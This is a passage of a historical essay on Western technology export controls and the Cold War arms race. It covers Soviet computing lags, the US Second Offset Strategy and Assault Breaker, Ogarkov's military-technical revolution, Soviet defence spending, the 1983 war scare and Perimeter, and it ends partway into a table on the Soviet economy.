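Most of these workarounds made equipment heavier or less flexible, which ruled them out for small guided weapons. The Argon-11S computer weighed 34 kilograms, according to the Russian Virtual Computer Museum, while a complete American Hellfire anti-tank missile weighed about 45 kilograms. Later computers were lighter, but a small missile still had little room for backup components.

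Weaker electronics most limited "fire-and-forget" missiles, which guide themselves to the target after launch. These missiles have to carry their own sensor and computer, so designers could not leave the hard calculations to a ground station as they had with the S-300. In 1983, American intelligence did not expect Soviet helicopters to have small fire-and-forget missiles until the mid-1990s.

The evidence on chips in Soviet weapons is mixed. According to the 1983 estimate, advanced microelectronics reached Soviet military systems only three to five years later than Western ones. In 1985, the CIA had no information that any specific Soviet military system contained a microprocessor, though it expected to find some soon. Both could be right if Soviet weapons used chips simpler than microprocessors, or if the CIA had not yet examined the weapons that contained them.

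Submarine detection also needed a lot of computing. A distant submarine's hum reaches an underwater microphone mixed with the noise of waves, animals and other ships. A computer can pick out a steady hum from random noise by adding up the sound at each frequency over time. Using 100 times as many samples makes the hum stand out roughly ten times as clearly. The computer has to repeat this for many frequencies and directions, quickly enough for a ship to act on the result.

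According to the 1983 estimate, the Soviets would remain unable to find and follow Western missile submarines systematically in the open ocean. Weak signal processing was only one reason. American submarines were quieter than Soviet ones, and the ocean limits how far away anyone can detect a submarine. Better computers would have helped the Soviet navy, but probably not enough to make systematic tracking possible.

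The lag affected command networks more directly. These networks had to combine reports from many places, store them and send up-to-date information to commanders. That required fast disks, large software programs and reliable links between computers, and the Soviets were weak in all three. American analysts still considered Soviet command systems effective, but expected poor computers and networking to keep limiting their performance.

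These tasks were becoming more important. Gannes reported that computers and software made up an estimated 2 percent of the work of developing and building the American F-4 fighter in the 1960s, 26 percent for the F-15 and 43 percent for the F-18. The same trend was making American precision weapons possible.

In 1985 the CIA concluded that computer technology rarely limited a specific Soviet military programme. But it thought that the lack of fast computers had prevented, delayed or weakened systems that needed to process large amounts of data quickly, and that the effects on missile defence and command networks had probably been serious. The agency called this speculation, but said it had "reasonable confidence" in it.

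The CIA's first conclusion may understate how much weak computers held back Soviet weapons. The agency thought it probable both that cautious Soviet designers had seldom needed better computers and that planners had kept their requirements modest because they knew what Soviet computers could do. If planners never asked for a weapon because no Soviet computer could run it, American analysts would have had no delayed programme to find.

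Withholding computers and chips therefore probably did little to weaken Soviet intercontinental missiles, tanks or large air defence systems. It could have mattered more for missile defence, command networks and small guided weapons, but Soviet industry's own failures with software, disks and mass production also held those systems back.

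## The US Second Offset Strategy and Soviet fears of a military-technical revolution

From the mid-1970s, tasks that Soviet electronics handled worst were central to American military plans, including guiding small missiles and combining reports from many sensors. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, and William Perry, the Pentagon's top weapons development official, wanted to use microelectronics to make up for NATO's smaller forces. Later writers called this the Second Offset Strategy, counting President Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1950s as the first.

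### Outnumbered, with nuclear parity

Perry recalled in *Perry on Precision Strike* (1997) that in 1977 the Soviet Union and its allies had about three times as many tanks, artillery pieces and armoured personnel carriers as the West. The gap in manpower was much smaller. Gannes put Soviet land forces in Europe at roughly 2.8 million in 1985, compared with 2.3 million for NATO.

NATO had relied on the threat of nuclear weapons to offset the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces. That threat became harder to believe by the 1970s, because the Soviet Union had roughly matched the American nuclear arsenal and a NATO nuclear strike on Soviet tanks could have led to a Soviet strike on American cities.

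Soviet commanders planned to attack in waves, or echelons. The first would open gaps in NATO's line, and later waves held far to the rear would then advance through them. Dima Adamsky explains in *The Soviet Military-Technical Revolution* that the Soviets spread out their forces this way to make them less vulnerable to nuclear attack. If NATO could destroy the later waves before they reached the front, its troops would have far fewer tanks to fight at once.

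In 1975 a Pentagon planning group studied how guided weapons had performed in Vietnam and the Middle East. It recommended conventional weapons with "near zero miss", according to a speech published by the Department of War (formerly the Defense Department). In 1978 Perry told Congress of three aims for American forces: to see every important target on the battlefield at any time, to hit any target they could see, and to destroy any target they could hit. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a study for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, traces what became of these aims.

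All of this depended on chips. Radars needed fast processors to pick out moving vehicles, and small guided weapons needed their own computers. A satellite navigation receiver had to work out its position from the timing of several radio signals. Engineers also used computers to design stealth aircraft, whose shapes scatter radar signals away from the radar. Small Wars Journal points out that an unguided shell tends to miss by more as the range increases, but a weapon that corrects its course until impact can be as accurate at maximum range as against a target in plain view.

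### Assault Breaker, step by step

DARPA's most ambitious attempt to meet Perry's three aims was Assault Breaker. In 1975 Leland Strom, a radar expert at the agency, suggested using one radar to track both a group of tanks and the missile flying towards them, much as air defences did with aircraft. The agency's director, Robert Fossum, agreed to fund the project in May 1978. Congress at first withheld the money, so DARPA started testing with its own funds.

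The system was meant to work like this:

1. An aircraft behind NATO's front line scans enemy territory with a radar called Pave Mover, which can pick out moving vehicles.
2. A coordination centre combines the radar data with other intelligence and chooses a target.
3. A launcher on the ground or an aircraft fires a missile, which at first steers using its own motion sensors.
4. Pave Mover tracks the missile and the tanks together and sends the missile a corrected course.
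5. Near the tanks, the missile releases a load of small weapons called submunitions.
6. Each submunition searches for a tank and attacks it.

The correction in flight was essential because a tank column driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 2.5 kilometres in five minutes, which could take it well outside the area the submunitions would search.

DARPA tested two kinds of submunition. One glided over a strip of ground 500 to 1,000 metres wide, searched for a tank by its heat and flew into it. The other, called Skeet, scanned the ground as it fell and fired a metal slug at its target from about 100 metres away. Weapons like Skeet cost a fifth to a tenth as much as the gliding kind, but searched only about a fiftieth of the area.

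Each missile could carry 20 submunitions, according to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*. If a quarter of them each hit a different tank, one missile would destroy five tanks, and 60 missiles would destroy 300. But if each of the first five steps worked 90 percent of the time, all five would work only 59 percent of the time, and NATO would need about 100 missiles to destroy the same number. Fossum worried that the system was "fragile" because it linked several capabilities that nobody had proved in combat.

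### What the tests showed

The contractors made 14 test flights in 1981 and 1982, and few went smoothly. DARPA had already dropped one type of submunition, guided by a small radar, after it failed its free-fall tests in 1980.

In the last test, in late 1982, five heat-seeking submunitions hit five stationary tanks, one each. A radar on the ground replaced Pave Mover. Skeet hit nothing in the final tests. DARPA never tried the system against several moving vehicles at once. General Donald Keith, who ran the Army's research, told Congress that even after a successful demonstration, engineers would still have to make the sensor and warhead small enough for a missile.

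The tests showed that the main parts could work, but the armed forces never fielded the complete system:

| Part | Plan | What the armed forces got |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne radar | Track tanks and steer missiles towards them | JSTARS, an aircraft that tracked vehicles but still could not redirect missiles in 2003 |
| Army missile | Scatter guided anti-tank submunitions | ATACMS, first fielded in 1990 with a warhead for soft targets such as supply depots |
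| Air Force missile | Launch a similar missile from aircraft | A cruise missile project instead, which the Pentagon cancelled after the estimated price per missile nearly tripled |
| Guided submunitions | Destroy moving tanks from far away | Small numbers for the Army from 2002, cancelled in 2003; Skeet in bombs dropped by aircraft, after the Cold War |

Rivalry between the services was a large part of the problem. Assault Breaker would have made the Army depend on Air Force radar and required the Air Force to find targets for the Army. The missiles also competed for money with new tanks and fighters. The two services started a joint missile programme, but the Air Force withdrew its staff from the project office in September 1984.

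DARPA's *Assault Breaker* credits the programme with laying the foundation for JSTARS and ATACMS. This is fair, but Van Atta and colleagues concluded that the programme largely failed to move from demonstration to a working system, and that the weapons came too late to influence the Cold War much. Soviet officers, however, had been following the work since the 1970s.

### Ogarkov and the military-technical revolution

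Soviet military theorists thought that technology had transformed warfare twice in the twentieth century, first through aircraft and tanks and then through nuclear weapons and missiles. In the mid-1970s they decided that electronics and precision weapons were starting a third transformation, which they called a military-technical revolution. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, became the idea's best-known advocate.

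In *Marshal Ogarkov Writes on Victory Anniversary*, Ogarkov (1984) argued that both sides had so many nuclear weapons that neither could destroy the other's in a single strike. An attacker would always face a crushing reply, so building more of them was pointless. If a nuclear war was unwinnable, better conventional weapons mattered more.

In May 1984 Ogarkov told *Red Star*, the Soviet army newspaper, that new conventional weapons were becoming almost as effective as weapons of mass destruction. FitzGerald (1986), in *Marshal Ogarkov On Modern War*, found similar statements by other senior officers. One general wrote in 1980 that conventional weapons could do many jobs once reserved for tactical nuclear weapons. Gannes reports that Ogarkov expected new Western technology to increase the striking power of conventional weapons at least tenfold.

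Accuracy can replace a great deal of explosive. As with nuclear missiles, halving the miss distance is worth about as much as an eightfold increase in explosive power. By the same rule, a warhead that misses by 5 metres instead of 100 needs 1/8,000 as much explosive. About 125 kilograms exploding 5 metres from a bunker would produce roughly the same blast pressure on it as a one-kiloton nuclear warhead exploding 100 metres away. The comparison holds only for a single target in a known position. A nuclear weapon also devastates the surrounding area, so conventional weapons could match its effect on an army only in large numbers and with sensors to find each target.

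### The reconnaissance-strike complex

Soviet theorists called the combination of sensors, command posts and long-range weapons a reconnaissance-strike complex. They wanted to link the parts closely enough for troops to find a target and hit it before it could move or hide. The US Assault Breaker program was an early attempt to build one.

Soviet publications attributed the idea to the US military, and a Soviet military dictionary listed it as a foreign term, while American specialists considered it a Soviet concept. According to American sources cited by Adamsky, Soviet analysts who studied the Assault Breaker tests gave the United States far more credit than it deserved.

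Adamsky's main argument is that the Soviets better understood the technology in which the Americans led. In the early 1980s the US Army and NATO adopted plans for striking deep behind the front, which most Western commanders saw as a better way to attack the Soviet second wave. Soviet theorists saw a change in warfare as a whole. For instance, a defender whose weapons could reach far into the enemy's rear could strike troops while they were still gathering instead of waiting for them to attack. Soviet ideas also influenced the West. Adamsky writes in *The US Revolution in Military Affairs* that the Army's new doctrine closely resembled Soviet theories from the 1920s.

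The Soviet armed forces acted on these ideas. In a large exercise in 1981, they practised sending armoured groups deep into NATO territory much earlier than before, partly to give NATO less chance to hit them on the way. In 1983 they trained for a war in which both sides had precision weapons, and from 1984 they also held large defensive exercises. According to an interview record published by the National Security Archive, General Andrian Danilevich, a strategist on the General Staff, led the team that wrote and revised a top-secret manual on deep operations between 1977 and 1986.

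### How afraid were the Soviets?

The exercises and the secret manual show that the General Staff took precision weapons seriously. Published articles are harder to interpret. FitzGerald notes that Soviet writers often described their own plans as if they were American doctrine, so an article about an American threat could have been a proposal for Soviet forces. The General Staff also wanted a larger budget and could use an alarming American threat to justify it.

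Soviet theorists at first assumed that both sides would acquire the new weapons at the same rate, which would give the advantage to whichever side learned to use them best. But in 1978 Soviet military intelligence warned that NATO might soon achieve a technological surprise, and by the mid-1980s Ogarkov was writing that there were too few of the new weapons to reorganise Soviet forces around them.

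Ogarkov lost his post in September 1984. Many people at the time thought he was removed for demanding new technology, but FitzGerald found no sign of a dispute about it within the military. Other senior officers, including Defense Minister Dmitry Ustinov, had also called for modernisation. Adamsky says Ustinov and Ogarkov fell out over the invasion of Afghanistan, which Ogarkov had opposed, and then over procurement and other issues. The two accounts are compatible if Ustinov accepted the need for new weapons but disliked Ogarkov's plans for getting them.

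Ogarkov's successors could not carry out his programme either. The Soviet economy could not supply the equipment, and Mikhail Gorbachev, who became leader in 1985, did not want to pay for it. In Afghanistan, Soviet troops tried to link reconnaissance and fire in a few small operations but could not do it across the country.

### Andrew Marshall and the 1992 assessment

Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studied the long-term military competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. In a foreword to the office's *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992), he recalled that in the mid to late 1970s his staff had noticed the Soviet writings on a military-technical revolution, for which the United States was already laying the groundwork.

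Marshall's office did not circulate its own full assessment until July 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. According to CSBA's *The Maturing Revolution in Military Affairs*, Andrew Krepinevich, an Army lieutenant colonel, wrote the assessment to test whether Soviet theorists were right that precision weapons, wide-area sensors and computerised command would fundamentally change war. He raised four issues for senior officials: which innovations to choose, how to encourage innovation, how to buy weapons, and what role allies should play. The office planned to focus next on innovation and trying out new ways of fighting.

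The assessment supports Adamsky's view that American theory lagged behind Soviet theory. It also makes it less likely that Brown and Perry, who wanted to stop Soviet tanks in Europe, had planned a revolution in warfare from the start.

### The Gulf War

In early 1991 the United States and its allies drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Iraq had the same type of Soviet air defence network that had caused serious trouble for American-made aircraft in Vietnam and in the Arab–Israeli war of 1973. F-117 stealth aircraft helped the United States win control of the air early.

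Two JSTARS aircraft, still in development, flew 49 missions. During the battle for the town of Khafji, JSTARS detected 80 Iraqi vehicles on their way to join the fighting, and American aircraft attacked and stopped them. This was close to Perry's aim of finding an enemy's second wave and attacking it before it arrived. But the attack came from piloted aircraft, whereas Assault Breaker was designed to use missiles. The Army fired only 32 ATACMS missiles, at targets such as air defence sites, artillery positions and bridges.

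The war is good evidence that the sensors, stealth aircraft and precision weapons were effective, but weaker evidence of how they would have performed in Europe. The Americans had months to move their forces into place, and they fought a much weaker enemy in open desert. Soviet troops could have hidden in forests and towns and used cheap countermeasures. A British defence analyst told Gannes that smoke was enough to defeat a laser-guided missile.

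The war came too late to explain Soviet fears in the 1980s, but Russian officers kept the theory after the Soviet Union broke up. A study released by the Department of Defense reports that the Russian military saw precision weapons and the systems linking them as revolutionising every aspect of warfare, and expected the side with the better reconnaissance and command systems to have the advantage.

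### Was there one strategy?

The Second Offset Strategy was less tidy than later accounts suggest. War on the Rocks, a website about defence policy, describes advances in stealth, precision weapons, intelligence and training that all served the single purpose of offsetting the Warsaw Pact's conventional superiority in Europe. Perry had clear aims, but he often had to push the services to pursue them. The Air Force saw little use for a slow stealth aircraft that would fly only at night. It agreed to help pay for the prototypes on the condition that later spending would not take money from programmes it cared about more.

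Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* traces the policy through four presidencies and says it took most of 20 years to produce results. This suggests a shared direction and some persistent officials rather than one overall plan. A War on the Rocks article notes that it is unclear whether the strategy would have stopped a Warsaw Pact attack.

Some in Washington also doubted that the United States was pulling away. A US commission warned in *Discriminate Deterrence* (January 1988) that the Soviets would erode the American lead in quality if their military research continued to exceed that of the United States. Officials on both sides were therefore warning that the other might get ahead, and these warnings helped to justify more spending on weapons in both countries.

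### Innovation or denial?

Perry protected the US lead in stealth through secrecy and speed. The Pentagon developed the F-117 as a highly classified project, and Perry chaired the panel that supervised it. The programme skipped the normal development and prototype stages to get a working aircraft in four years. CoCom's export controls contributed little to protecting stealth, because the danger to classified weapons came from spies rather than exporters.

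Export controls could have mattered more in the factories that made parts for such weapons. In 1979, while Brown and Perry were in office, Congress ordered a list of critical technologies that was meant to cover production equipment. Ogarkov had complained about quantity, and American methods and machinery could have greatly increased the output of Soviet chip plants. By restricting them, CoCom probably made a Soviet reconnaissance-strike complex harder to build.

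American technology kept advancing while the Soviet Union tried to catch up. In 1985 the Pentagon was spending nearly $9 billion a year on basic science and technology, including $194 million on a project to make chips a hundred times better by the end of the decade. It planned to use the first of these chips in 37 weapon systems by 1992. American engineers could also draw on a huge commercial electronics industry, which the Soviet Union lacked.

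A faster pace of innovation can widen the performance gap even if the lag in years stays the same. With a five-year Soviet lag, American chips are about 6 times as good as Soviet ones if performance doubles every two years, but about 10 times as good if it doubles every 18 months. At the slower pace, the United States and its allies would have to use export controls to delay the Soviets by another 20 months to reach the same tenfold gap.

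The experts the CIA convened in 1986 thought smart weapons and better reconnaissance could put the Soviets at a severe disadvantage. They also thought Soviet dependence on Western technology might give the West some leverage, but only if the allies acted together, because the American technical advantage was shrinking. Innovation probably contributed more to the American advantage in precision weapons than export controls did. To build their own, the Soviets needed money, political support and reliable factories, and export controls could directly affect only the factories.

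## Whether technology denial sped up the arms race

Withholding technology could have made the Soviet Union arm faster in three ways. Its generals could ask for more weapons to make up for their lower quality. Its ministries could spend more on building at home what they could not buy abroad. And leaders who saw their country falling behind could come to fear a surprise attack. But a missing part could delay a weapon, raise its cost or make it impossible to build, which would have slowed the race.

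### Numbers in place of quality

The CIA's *The Soviet Weapons Industry* (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had built more than 50,000 tanks, 50,000 aircraft and 270 submarines since 1965.

A simple model by the British engineer Frederick Lanchester shows how numbers can replace quality. If every weapon can fire at any enemy weapon, then:

strength of a force = effectiveness of each weapon × (number of weapons)²

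Even a country with excellent electronics might have chosen to buy many cheap tanks. Under Lanchester's square law, an army facing tanks four times as effective as its own needs only twice as many. The CIA estimated that the T-80, the newest Soviet tank, cost about three times as much as the older T-55. By the same law, three T-55s would at least match one T-80 unless the T-80 was more than nine times as effective. Numbers matter less in real battles, because terrain keeps many tanks from firing at once.

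The Soviet preference for quantity was also older than CoCom. In the late 1920s and 1930s, the government built its arms industry around semi-skilled workers and ordinary machine tools, and designers learned to design weapons these factories could make. The MiG-21 fighter's engine had 2,500 parts, while the American F-4's roughly comparable engine had 22,500. American factories of the 1930s could have made nearly all of the Soviet engine. The Soviet engine would have cost about a third as much as the American one, but it needed its first overhaul after 300 hours instead of 1,500.

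The Warsaw Pact had a threefold advantage in tanks, artillery and armoured personnel carriers, and neither side had a technological lead in tanks. This suggests that large numbers were not mainly a way of making up for missing electronics, since the Soviet surplus should then have been largest in weapons that depended on electronics. The extra tanks may have been meant to offset weaker aircraft and command networks. But NATO had chosen quality in 1952 because Soviet forces were already larger, so at least at the start, their size led to the policy of denial.

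The CIA found that by the mid-1980s the Soviets were making advanced weapons in smaller quantities, because each one cost more and could do more. CoCom was tightening its controls in those years, so if technology denial had pushed Moscow to favor quantity, those quantities should have grown.

### The cost of building at home

When a government has to make a part it would rather import, the part usually costs more. Whether its total spending then rises or falls depends on how badly it wants the part. Suppose denial multiplies the price of a radar by m, and planners respond by buying m^(−e) times as many, where e measures how readily they cut their order. Their spending is then multiplied by m^(1 − e).

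If the price rises by half and the planners insist on the same number of radars (e = 0), spending also rises by half. If they have a fixed budget (e = 1), they spend the same and get a third fewer radars. If they decide that some of the money is better spent elsewhere (e = 2), spending on radars falls by a third and the number ordered falls by more than half. They don't get more radars in any of these cases. Higher prices could therefore have made Soviet military spending grow faster while the number of weapons grew more slowly.

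Soviet planners probably fit the first case better than most governments would, because the armed forces had priority for resources. In 1983 the National Intelligence Council estimated that the military took about half of all Soviet research money and staff. The CIA found that research facilities for radars, communications and computers had grown faster than those for complete weapons. It attributed this to the growing complexity of Soviet equipment, which would have required more research under any trade policy.

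According to Noren, in *CIA's Analysis of the Soviet Economy*, a December 1986 CIA paper estimated that the Soviet Union was eight to nine years behind in advanced chips and might have been 18 to 19 years behind without Western equipment and know-how. Those lags are longer than most other CIA estimates for chips. If the difference between the two lags is roughly right, smuggling and legal sales had saved the Soviet chip industry about ten years. If a tighter embargo had stopped both, Moscow would have had to spend far more on chips or do without many of them, and it is hard to say which it would have chosen.

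Abraham Becker of RAND thought backwardness made the Soviets work harder. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy* (1988) quotes his comparison of the Soviet Union to a runner in the outer lane of a circular track, who has to run harder than a rival on the inside. But Becker was describing the whole technological lag, and CoCom caused only part of it. Soviet designers also asked for more Western technology each year, but this does not mean their budgets were growing.

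### How denial could have slowed the race

To the extent that CoCom caused the Soviet lag in computing, it held back missile defence, command networks and other programmes that needed fast computers.

Shortages could also have limited the overall Soviet military buildup. The CIA reported that military procurement took more than a quarter of Soviet machinery output, though it was no more than 7 percent of gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the country produced. It drew especially heavily on precision machine tools and electronic components. Civilian industry needed the same goods to modernise, and CoCom restricted many of them. By making these goods scarcer, CoCom increased what the rest of the economy had to give up for each new weapon.

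A Soviet slowdown could ease the competition only if American officials noticed it. Until 1982 the CIA believed that Soviet defence spending was still rising by 4 to 5 percent a year, although procurement had levelled off in the mid-1970s. The United States planned much of its build-up during those years. In 1986 CIA analysts thought an official American estimate projected more Soviet strategic weapons than Mikhail Gorbachev's economic plans would allow. MacEachin writes in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* that they tried to record a dissent.

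Soviet planners watched American weapons just as closely. They began developing the MiG-25 interceptor to stop the B-70, a fast, high-flying American bomber. The United States cancelled the B-70 in the early 1960s, but the Soviets went on to build hundreds of MiG-25s. Noren cites CIA research from 1988 which found that intelligence about Western weapons guided Soviet plans more generally. This is much more direct evidence of what drove Soviet programmes than anything linking them to the embargo.

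### The record by decade

If denial sped up the arms race, Soviet military spending should have grown faster when the controls were strict. The table sets CoCom's main changes beside the CIA's later estimates, adjusted for inflation:

| Period | Controls on the Soviet Union | Total defence spending | Weapons procurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | Very broad until 1954, then looser | Fell for several years after 1953 | Noren gives no separate trend |
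| 1960s | Fairly stable CoCom list; stricter American rules | Rapid growth, about 5% a year from the mid-1960s | Rapid growth, especially in missiles, ships and aircraft |
| 1970s | Looser, with many more exceptions | 4–5% a year until about 1975, then about 2% | Slower growth to 1974, then nearly flat |
| 1980s | Tighter from 1980 | About 2% a year to 1984, then faster for three years | Nearly flat to 1984, a spurt in 1985–87, then a sharp fall |

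In 1976 the CIA raised its estimate of Soviet defence spending in 1970 from 29 billion rubles to between 40 and 50 billion. About 90 percent of the increase came from a better understanding of Soviet prices and costs, not from the discovery of larger forces.

The second revision matters more here. In 1983 the CIA announced, over strong resistance from its own senior officials and the Defense Department, that Soviet procurement had been flat since 1976. The old figures showed Soviet spending growing steadily under both loose and strict controls, but the new ones showed it slowing during détente, about four years before Western governments tightened the controls.

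The Los Angeles Times article *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) both put Soviet arms procurement growth at about 1 percent a year from 1975 to 1981. For the next three years, the CIA kept its estimate at 1 percent, while the DIA estimated 3 to 4 percent. The DIA's figure was narrower, covering only 350 major weapon systems. If the DIA was right, procurement growth rose within two years of the tightening of technology controls, but also just after President Reagan took office and began to rearm.

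The table does not support the idea that strict controls quickly led to faster arming. Soviet spending started to fall while the embargo was at its broadest and grew fastest in the 1960s, when the CoCom list was much shorter. The table also does not show that the controls held spending down, since the slowdown of the mid-1970s came when Soviet buyers had unusually good access to Western technology.

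A delayed response is harder to rule out. The Soviets planned weapons in five-year blocks, so a reaction to the 1980 controls might not have appeared until about 1985, when procurement jumped. But a delayed response to the American build-up would look the same. The jump was also modest. The *Los Angeles Times* article "Soviets Must Do More to Reach Arms Cut Goal, U.S. Says" reports that total spending rose by about 3 percent in 1988, in line with the previous several years. That is well below the rate of the late 1960s.

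Other events explain the main turning points at least as well as technology denial does. Stalin died and the Korean War ended in 1953, and Nikita Khrushchev then sent millions of soldiers home. The growth of the 1960s followed the Cuban missile crisis and continued under Leonid Brezhnev, who built up nearly every part of the armed forces. Some of that growth was directed at China rather than the West. The CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* put forces along the Chinese border at a little over 10 percent of Soviet defence spending and found that their cost was growing more than twice as fast as the total.

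The CIA did not settle why procurement then stopped growing. Its published explanations included technical delays and shortages of energy, transport and raw materials. An unpublished draft argued that Soviet planners had intended slower growth from 1976. Export controls may have contributed to the technical delays, but they were probably not the main cause of the plateau, because they were loose when it began.

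Defence also took a fairly constant share of the Soviet economy after the 1950s. By Noren's figures, it fell from 24 percent of GNP in 1951 to 14 percent in 1959, then stayed between 14 and 16 percent until 1990. Soviet military spending therefore grew at about the same pace as the economy for thirty years, regardless of changes in CoCom's controls.

### RYAN and the 1983 war scare

In May 1981 Brezhnev and the KGB's chairman, Yuri Andropov, told senior KGB officers that the United States was preparing a secret nuclear attack. Andropov ordered Soviet intelligence to look for signs of one in an operation called RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". The texts of Andropov's speeches published by the National Security Archive (2018) support the earlier account of the KGB defector Oleg Gordievsky.

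The KGB took the job seriously enough to get funding for 300 new posts, according to East German notes described by Unredacted (2014). By 1984–85 it had a catalogue of 292 warning signs. Many of these concerned activity around government buildings in Washington, including the White House parking lot, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

Soviet alarm peaked in the autumn of 1983, around a NATO exercise called Able Archer that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Historians disagree about how close it came to causing a war. The CIA (1997) concluded that the Kremlin had also exploited the scare for domestic political purposes, so its frightening public statements are poor evidence of what Soviet leaders believed. But the worry was at least partly real. The National Security Archive's documents show that it reached the Politburo and the General Staff, and a CIA article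 released by the archive called Soviet fears exaggerated but "scarcely insane".

No document linking RYAN to the embargo seems to have surfaced. The published accounts connect it with American nuclear forces and with memories of Germany's surprise attack in 1941. The timing fits other explanations too. Andropov spoke 16 months after President Carter tightened export controls, 17 months after NATO decided to put new Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and four months after Reagan took office. A Pershing II would take less than ten minutes to reach its target, compared with about half an hour for a missile launched from the United States. Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II could hit Moscow, though American officials said it did not have the range.

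The best candidate for an indirect link between technology denial and the arms race is a KGB computer model. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* describes a declassified American report on it. The model used more than 40,000 weighted elements to calculate Soviet power, both economic and military, as a percentage of American power. Soviet officials considered 60 percent safe, but by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. Falling behind in technology would presumably have lowered the score and made an attack look more likely. But the score would also have dropped if Soviet mismanagement had caused the lag, or if the United States had bought more missiles.

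Poor electronics could also have made the Soviets more likely to mistake something harmless for an attack. On 26 September 1983 their warning satellites reported five American missiles after sunlight reflected off clouds, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Better sensors and software might have prevented the false alarm, which is a fair argument against withholding technology that helps a rival tell whether it is under attack. However, access to good chips did not guarantee accurate warnings. In June 1980 a single faulty chip caused American warning computers to report a Soviet attack.

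### Perimeter

The Soviets also built Perimeter, sometimes called the "Dead Hand", as a backup system for ordering a nuclear strike if an attack killed their leaders before they could respond. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the General Staff was lost, a small crew in a protected bunker could launch command rockets. As these flew across the country, they would radio launch orders to the surviving missiles. Designers had considered a fully automatic version, but by most accounts the one they built left the last step to the crew.

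Engineers began work on Perimeter in 1974, when Moscow was buying Western factories and CoCom was approving nearly every exception request. The project therefore predated the war scare and the tighter controls, although the system did not go on duty until January 1985. The engineers were worried about a sudden strike by American missiles, and Soviet access to Western computers would not have made those missiles slower or less accurate.

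## Whether denial and the Strategic Defense Initiative helped end the Cold War

The Cold War ended in stages. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles. A year later Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by half a million troops, and in 1989 he let Eastern Europe's communist governments fall. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991.

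Some writers credit American pressure, including technology controls and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. They often run together three separate claims:

- Technology denial weakened the Soviet economy.
- Technological inferiority persuaded Soviet leaders to change course.
- SDI forced them to make concessions on arms control.

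Any one of these claims could be true without the others. For instance, Soviet leaders could have worried about falling behind even if CoCom did little to cause the lag.

### Reagan's economic directives

Reagan's order lifting the pipeline sanctions in November 1982, the White House's *East-West Economic Relations and Poland-Related Sanctions* (1982), is usually called NSDD-66. It listed what he wanted from the allies in return:

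- no purchases of Soviet gas beyond those already agreed for the pipeline's first line, and faster development of alternatives such as Norwegian gas
- more critical technology on the CoCom list, and better enforcement
- controls on some advanced equipment outside the list, including equipment for the oil and gas industry
- tougher terms for government-backed loans, such as larger down payments and shorter repayment periods

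In January 1983 Reagan signed a broader order, *U.S. Relations with the USSR* (NSDD-75). According to the State Department, Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia on Reagan's staff, drafted it. The order combined resistance to Soviet expansion, pressure on the Soviet system from within, and negotiation. Its main aim in trade was to keep Western technology from helping the Soviet military build-up. Under the order, officials were also to avoid subsidising the Soviet economy or making Moscow's spending choices much easier, since that would reduce the pressure for reform.

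A cheap Western loan, for example, might pay for a fertiliser plant while Soviet factories went on making tanks. Without the loan, planners would have to give up some tanks or some fertiliser.

Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994) presents Reagan's policies as a secret strategy that hastened the Soviet collapse. *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War* (Lazzari, 2008), a naval officer's thesis, calls the book the standard-bearer for the view that Reagan won the Cold War. The directives support Schweizer in showing that officials wanted to put the Soviet system under strain, but their goals were more modest than his subtitle suggests. Under NSDD-75, officials sought gradual change "within the narrow limits available to us", expected no rapid breakthrough and still allowed grain sales. Reagan signed the directive two months before he announced SDI, and it contains nothing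 about missile defence.

### Isolation and the Soviet economy

The political scientists Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, make a more careful case that isolation hurt the Soviet Union. They argue that in the late 1970s and 1980s, new technology became so expensive and risky to develop that Western companies increasingly shared the work with foreign partners. One study they cite counted an average of 6.5 new alliances a year between companies in information technology and biotechnology in 1970–75, and 271 a year in 1984–87. By many estimates, over 90 percent of alliances in the 1980s were within North America, Western Europe and Japan. Western companies also spread their production across more countries.

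If a new generation of chips cost $1 billion to develop, four Western companies could pay $250 million each and sell the chips around the world. A Soviet ministry would have to pay the full billion and could sell only within the Soviet bloc. Isolation would therefore cost the Soviet Union more as development costs rose, even if its factories got no worse. Companies cooperated most in industries such as computers, chips and aerospace, which also supplied the armed forces.

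CoCom and the Soviet government were both partly responsible for this isolation. The Soviet government legalised foreign investment in 1987, for the first time since the 1920s, but did not let foreigners own a majority of a joint venture until December 1988. A Western chipmaker looking for a Soviet partner in 1980 would have faced restrictions under Soviet law as well as export controls.

The timing also suggests that other problems did more damage. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960. Brooks and Wohlforth date a sharper downturn to the mid-1970s, when the controls were fairly loose and the Soviets were buying Western factories.

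Oil mattered more than chips to Soviet trade. The Soviet Union paid for much of its imported grain and machinery with oil, and the world price fell by about half in 1986. Yegor Gaidar, the economist who led Russia's first post-Soviet reforms, later made this loss central to his account of the Soviet collapse. Schweizer stresses oil too, but gives Washington some credit for encouraging Saudi Arabia to pump more. The Saudis had their own reason to do so, since they had been losing customers to other producers.

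Reagan's trade policy may have made the oil problem worse. Limits on oil equipment exports could raise production costs, and tighter credit made it harder to cover lost income. But Soviet extraction costs were rising anyway, because the easiest fields were running out.

Gorbachev's early policies did not help. He became leader in March 1985 and at first tried to speed up growth without changing the basic system, while also increasing military spending. Brooks and Wohlforth give these figures for the following years:

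| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
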